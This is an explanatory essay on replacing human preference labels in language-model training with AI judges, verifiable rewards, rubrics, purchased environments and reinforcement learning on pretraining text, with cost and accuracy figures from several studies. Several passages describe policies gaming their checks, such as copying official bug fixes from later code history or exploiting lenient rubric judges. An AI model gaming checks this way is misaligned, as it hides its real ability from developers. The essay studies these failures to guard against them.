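The smallest change to RLHF is to have a language model pick the better of two responses and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, the judging model's instructions come from a constitution, a short list of written principles about how the model being trained should behave. People write this list instead of making thousands of judgements about harmful answers. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow the principles, and supervised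 fine-tuning trains it on the rewritten versions. It then uses the principles to compare pairs of responses, and these preferences train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, so its results could not show whether AI preferences were as good as human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the two directly. Google's PaLM 2 Large judged pairs of responses, and the policy was a much smaller PaLM 2 model. For each pair, the judge wrote a short explanation and then assigned probabilities to "1" and "2", the labels for the two responses. The order of the responses affected its choice, so the researchers ran it again with the order reversed and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on these probabilities and another on human labels, then used each to train a policy, which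 people evaluated.

| Result | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the supervised model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the supervised model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences in win rate were not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised model. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates to 59% and 61%, so AI feedback still performed about as well as human feedback, but both results were less impressive.

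Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. At those prices, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people. The estimate used GPT-4's price in 2023 and left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge.

The judge does not have to be larger than the policy. With a judge of the same size, the trained policy still beat the supervised model on summaries 68% of the time. That figure rose to 74% when the judge scored each rollout from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model. Direct scoring also avoids having a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes. However, the judge has to run on every rollout, which takes a lot of compute if the judge is large.

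Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels. In helpful dialogue, their accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 76.0%, yet policies trained with the two kinds of reward model did equally well. So a reward model's agreement with people is an imperfect guide to how useful it will be in training.

### Bias in the judge

More labels average out a judge's random errors but not its biases. Developers know about position bias and can cancel it by reversing the order of the responses. A bias such as GPT-4o's preference for wrong mathematical answers written in a friendly style has no equally simple fix.

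*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where AI labels did not help. GPT-4o's labels matched human ones on 74.7% of comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data. A policy trained on the AI labels with DPO beat its starting model only 49.2% of the time, while one trained on human labels won 55.7%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rates were close, at 59.2% with AI labels and 60.2% with human labels. A Claude model picked the winners, so its biases may have affected these results.

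Lee and colleagues had good results with AI feedback on dialogue from the same source. They chose the best judging prompt for each task. Xu and colleagues deliberately did little tuning, to imitate a supplier that can't see all of a customer's data. The training methods and evaluators also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much the prompt mattered.

Developers can use a few human labels to correct an AI judge's average bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites work on combining many biased AI labels with a small set of good human ones. In a simple version, people and the judge label the same sample, and the developer uses the average difference between their labels to adjust the judge's results on a much larger set.

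How much an automated judge reduces the number of human labels needed depends heavily on how often it agrees with people. Suppose the developer wants to estimate a policy's win rate, and both people and the judge favour the policy about half the time. If they agree on 78% of pairs, the best way of combining their labels still needs 69% as many human labels as an equally precise estimate from human labels alone. If they agree on 95%, it needs only 19% as many.

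### Sending only the hard cases to people

A developer can further reduce the number of human labels needed by choosing which pairs people see. Xu and colleagues propose a method in which GPT-4o first labels every pair and a reward model trains on those labels. The program then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label. When the reward model scores the response GPT-4o labeled as worse much higher than the other, the program reverses the label. It sends the next most doubtful pairs to people.

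The next reward model trains on the human labels and on AI labels consistent with the previous model's scores. The program leaves out many of the uncertain pairs and repeats each human label several times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. The cycle repeats for several rounds on a quarter of the data, and then the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

When people labelled 6% of the dialogue comparisons, the reward model agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. For summaries, people labelled 7%, and agreement was 88.0%, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. In dialogue, the final policy beat its starting model 58.1% of the time when people labelled selected pairs, compared with 52.5% when they labelled the same number of random pairs. Selecting pairs also produced a better policy than training entirely on human labels,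 perhaps because the selection removed some noisy labels. Without any human labels, five rounds of the same process raised the reward model's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, labeling 100,000 comparisons would cost $67,000 with people, $6,000 with a model, and about $10,000 with a model plus people for 6% of the pairs. Training a new reward model in every round requires some extra computation.

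The accuracy figures are surprisingly high. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on all the human labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and reached only 72% to 76% accuracy on held-out comparisons. The two studies probably used test sets of different difficulty, so 89.6% may not be achievable on ordinary, noisy judgements. The human labels also came from existing datasets, whereas in a new project training would have to pause for labellers in every round.

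### Rewards from a program

Verifiable rewards remove the need to judge individual responses. In the definition that Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use, a fixed program V gives a response o the reward V(o, a), where a is the known answer. If the question is 17 × 24, the program checks whether the final number in the response is 408.

Checking responses against known answers requires no preference model, because there is no human preference to predict. Unlike a reward model, the check works equally well on responses that differ from any before them. People still have to write the questions and answers, or a program that generates them, but each question can then be used to score any number of rollouts.

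A check is usually narrower than the task it represents, and a policy can exploit the difference. Suppose a policy has to fix a bug, and a program checks whether certain tests pass. If the files include the project's later history, the policy can find the official fix and copy it. Suppose also that, before training, the policy writes its own fix 1% of the time, copies the official one 2% of the time and fails otherwise. Both kinds of success earn a reward of 1, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor in the optimal policy. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy passes 99.9% of the time, and two thirds of its passes are copies.

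If the policy could already fix the bug itself half the time, only about 4% of its passes would be copies after training. Rare exploits therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, where legitimate successes are also rare.

### What environments cost

For work that involves more than writing an answer, the policy needs an environment, which is the software it acts in, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task within an environment has a prompt and a grader that scores the result. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers, nine in calls and nine in writing.

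| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 environment with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Coding environments often contain a single task, because setting up a repository is fairly cheap. Even so, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

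Testing is a large part of the work of building a task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to gaming as a task's most important quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Policies had gamed tasks by looking up solutions online or reading later versions of the code. Gaming remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. The interviews provide no measured rate of gaming, and some interviewees sell environments, but researchers who buy them described the same problem.

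A task must also be solvable but not too easy. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 rollouts includes at least one success 73% of the time. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, and the supplier may need to pay another person to solve it without seeing the answer. Developers may discard a task once the policy passes about 70% of the time, so they have to keep buying harder ones.

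Suppliers said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. One worry was that contractors would use language models to write the tasks. A researcher also complained that many environments were useless, buggy copies of websites.

### How much to spend on a task

In Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the argument for expensive tasks starts from the computing that each one uses. The authors took the price of xAI's Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens, as the value of the computing needed to generate them. By their account, attempts at advanced tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and they expected 500,000 within a year. With 64 attempts per task,

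500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

for one training run. They assumed that a developer uses each task in five runs, which makes $2,400. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the total would be $480.

They conclude that developers should pay up to a few thousand dollars per task, because poor tasks would waste the computing. They work for Mechanize, which builds such tasks, and their article ends by advertising jobs for software engineers. Barber and Denain cite $2,400 as an estimate of what developers spend, but the figure was a forecast. The forecast also uses the $15 price that customers pay, which may be well above the developer's computing costs.

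Spending more on computing per task strengthens the case for buying better tasks, but the right price also depends on how much more those tasks improve the model, which has to be measured. Suppose a developer can buy tasks for $100 or $2,000. If the computing for each task costs $2,400, the totals are $2,500 and $4,400, so the expensive task is worth buying if it improves the model at least 1.76 times as much as the cheaper one. If the computing costs only $480, the totals are $580 and $2,480, and the expensive task has to improve the model at least 4.3 times as much.

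### Rubrics

Rubrics fall between human judgement and programmed checks, because people write the criteria but a judge model applies them. Lambert describes them as a way to extend reinforcement learning to areas without verifiable answers, using much of the same software as AI feedback.

In the earlier example of a question about ending a lease, a lawyer might give 5 points for the right notice period and 3 for mentioning a common exception, and deduct 4 for an invented court case. An answer that does all three gets 4 points out of 8. The judge answers three narrow questions, which is usually easier than deciding which of two long answers is better. If the score looks wrong, the developer can see which criterion is responsible.

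The policy can exploit both the judge and the list of criteria. It might mention several notice periods, and a lenient judge may give it credit for including the right one. It gets no reward for pointing out a second problem the tenant has if that problem isn't on the list. Adding criteria helps but makes more work for the lawyer and the judge. With ten criteria and 64 rollouts, the judge has to give 640 verdicts for one prompt.

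Barber and Denain's interviews give no separate price for rubrics, because suppliers sell them as part of a task, to grade it. If a task costs $200 to $2,000 and its rubric is used to score 64 rollouts in each of five runs, the human work costs between $0.63 and $6.25 per scored rollout. The lower figure is close to the 2023 price of one ordinary human comparison. A comparison by the $400-an-hour lawyer in the earlier example cost $40.

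### Preference labels in pretraining text

Automated scores can also guide pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence or line of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model then learned by ordinary next-token prediction. To get good text from the finished model, they started its output with the "good" marker. The model could still learn facts and grammar from an abusive comment, but it learned to associate the abuse with the "bad" marker.

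They tested this on models with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of text. A classifier scored how offensive each sentence was, and programs detected personal information and violations of a style guide for Python code. The average offensiveness score of the models' output was 0.0141 with standard pretraining and 0.0011 with markers. Language ability was about the same, though standard pretraining did better on programming problems. Removing the bad text also reduced unwanted output, but in two of the three tasks it harmed general ability more than any other method.

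Using the markers throughout training worked better than adding them later. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers from the start, 0.0018 when they were added for the second half of training, and about 0.0023 when they were added for the last tenth. After ten rounds of automated attempts to elicit personal information, the model with markers from the start was only as bad as the model with late markers had been after one round.

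This does not show that marked pretraining works better than RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments, so they left it out of the comparison. They also measured unwanted output with the same scorers that had labelled the training text, so a model that had learned a scorer's mistakes would look better than it was.

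Scoring adds little computation when the scorer is much smaller than the language model. For each token, scoring takes two operations per parameter of the scorer, while pretraining takes six per parameter of the language model. The offensiveness classifier was about as large as the language model, so it added roughly a third to the computation for pretraining. A one-billion-parameter scorer would add 0.5% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

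The greater drawback is inflexibility, because a developer that changes its standards, as OpenAI did while developing InstructGPT, has to repeat the pretraining or correct the model with later training anyway.

### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

Verifiable rewards need questions with known answers, and ordinary text contains a huge supply of them because every passage has a known continuation. In 2025, several groups used these known continuations to train models to reason before predicting. Dong and colleagues introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called RLPT, and *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) proposed a third.

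| Method | What the policy predicts | Reward | Rollouts per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | The next token | 1 if it matches the text, otherwise 0 | 8 |
| RLPT | The next sentence, or a missing one | 1 if a judge model finds the same meaning, otherwise 0 | 8 |
| RLP | The next token | The increase in its log-probability due to the reasoning | 16 |

Suppose the text continues with "Moon". A slowly updated copy of the model gives that word a probability of 0.2 without reasoning, and the model gives it 0.4 after reasoning. Under RLP, the reward for the reasoning is log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. The reward is negative if the reasoning lowers the probability. RPT gives a reward only if the model names "Moon" as its prediction, so reasoning that nearly worked is scored the same as reasoning that was useless.

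Dong and colleagues used reinforcement pre-training (RPT) to train a 14-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Its accuracy on hard-to-predict tokens rose from 20.4% to 23.8%. After further reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, it scored 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. But the original model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about using RPT on a model that has only been pretrained.

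Li and colleagues used a wider range of text and applied RLPT to base models after supervised fine-tuning. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 39.4% on difficult science questions and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. These comparisons are with the model before RLPT, so some of the gain could come from additional training of any kind.

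Each predicted token requires a lot of computation. If the policy writes eight pieces of reasoning with 1,000 tokens each, generating and training on them takes about 64,000 operations per parameter, compared with six for the same target in ordinary pretraining. Generation is also slow, so the difference in time is probably larger.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues provide the best test of whether this justifies the extra computing. They applied RLP to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using 170 million tokens of text, scoring one randomly chosen prediction per document. They estimate that this took as much computing as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens. The run had 200 steps of 512 documents, so each scored prediction took as much computing as ordinary training on about 59,000 tokens. The model's average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 34.2% to 43.4%, while ordinary training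 with the same amount of computing raised it to 38.0%.

Later training reduced the advantage. In another experiment, a model trained with RLP led one that had continued ordinary pretraining by 5.2 points, but by only 2.6 after both went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead over the base model shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. RLPT's gain on AIME likewise shrank from 6.6 points to 2.3 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It therefore seems that later training would have provided much of the early gain anyway, though a lead of two or three points may still be valuable.

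These methods replace the answer keys used for verifiable rewards but not human preferences, because they reward a policy for predicting the next part of a text, even if that text is false or offensive.

### Tasks without a cheap check

Automated checks are cheapest when a task has one correct result that is easy to compare with the model's output. For many tasks, automated checks cover only part of what people want.

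| Task | Available check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | Compare the final answer | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Software repair | Run tests | Code that works but is hard to maintain |
| Legal advice | Judge model with a rubric | A problem that no criterion covers |
| Short story | Judge model, or readers | With a judge model, whether people enjoy it |
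| Research paper | Expert review | Errors that the reviewers overlook |

Expert review is too slow to use as a direct reward. If a review takes three hours, scoring 64 papers written for one prompt takes 192 hours.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first evaluations of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading AI agents. The rejections are good evidence that these agents were weak at one demanding kind of work when tested. A single round of evaluation can't show that the gap is growing, or that a lack of easily obtained rewards caused it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

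Evidence is mixed on whether skills learned on tasks with cheap checks carry over to other work. If they did, the lack of cheap checks for other tasks would matter less. One founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised one model's scores on many other tasks but lowered another model's.

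RLP's results look more encouraging. Training on mathematical text alone raised the average science score from 34.5% to 41.6%. Training on science text alone raised the average mathematics score from 36.0% to 49.2%, slightly more than training on mathematical text did. The subject of the text made little difference, so the model may have learned something general about reasoning, or merely how to lay out and finish its answers. Science and mathematics tests also both have answer keys, so lawyers and researchers would have to judge the model's work before and after training to show whether the gains extend to legal advice or research papers.
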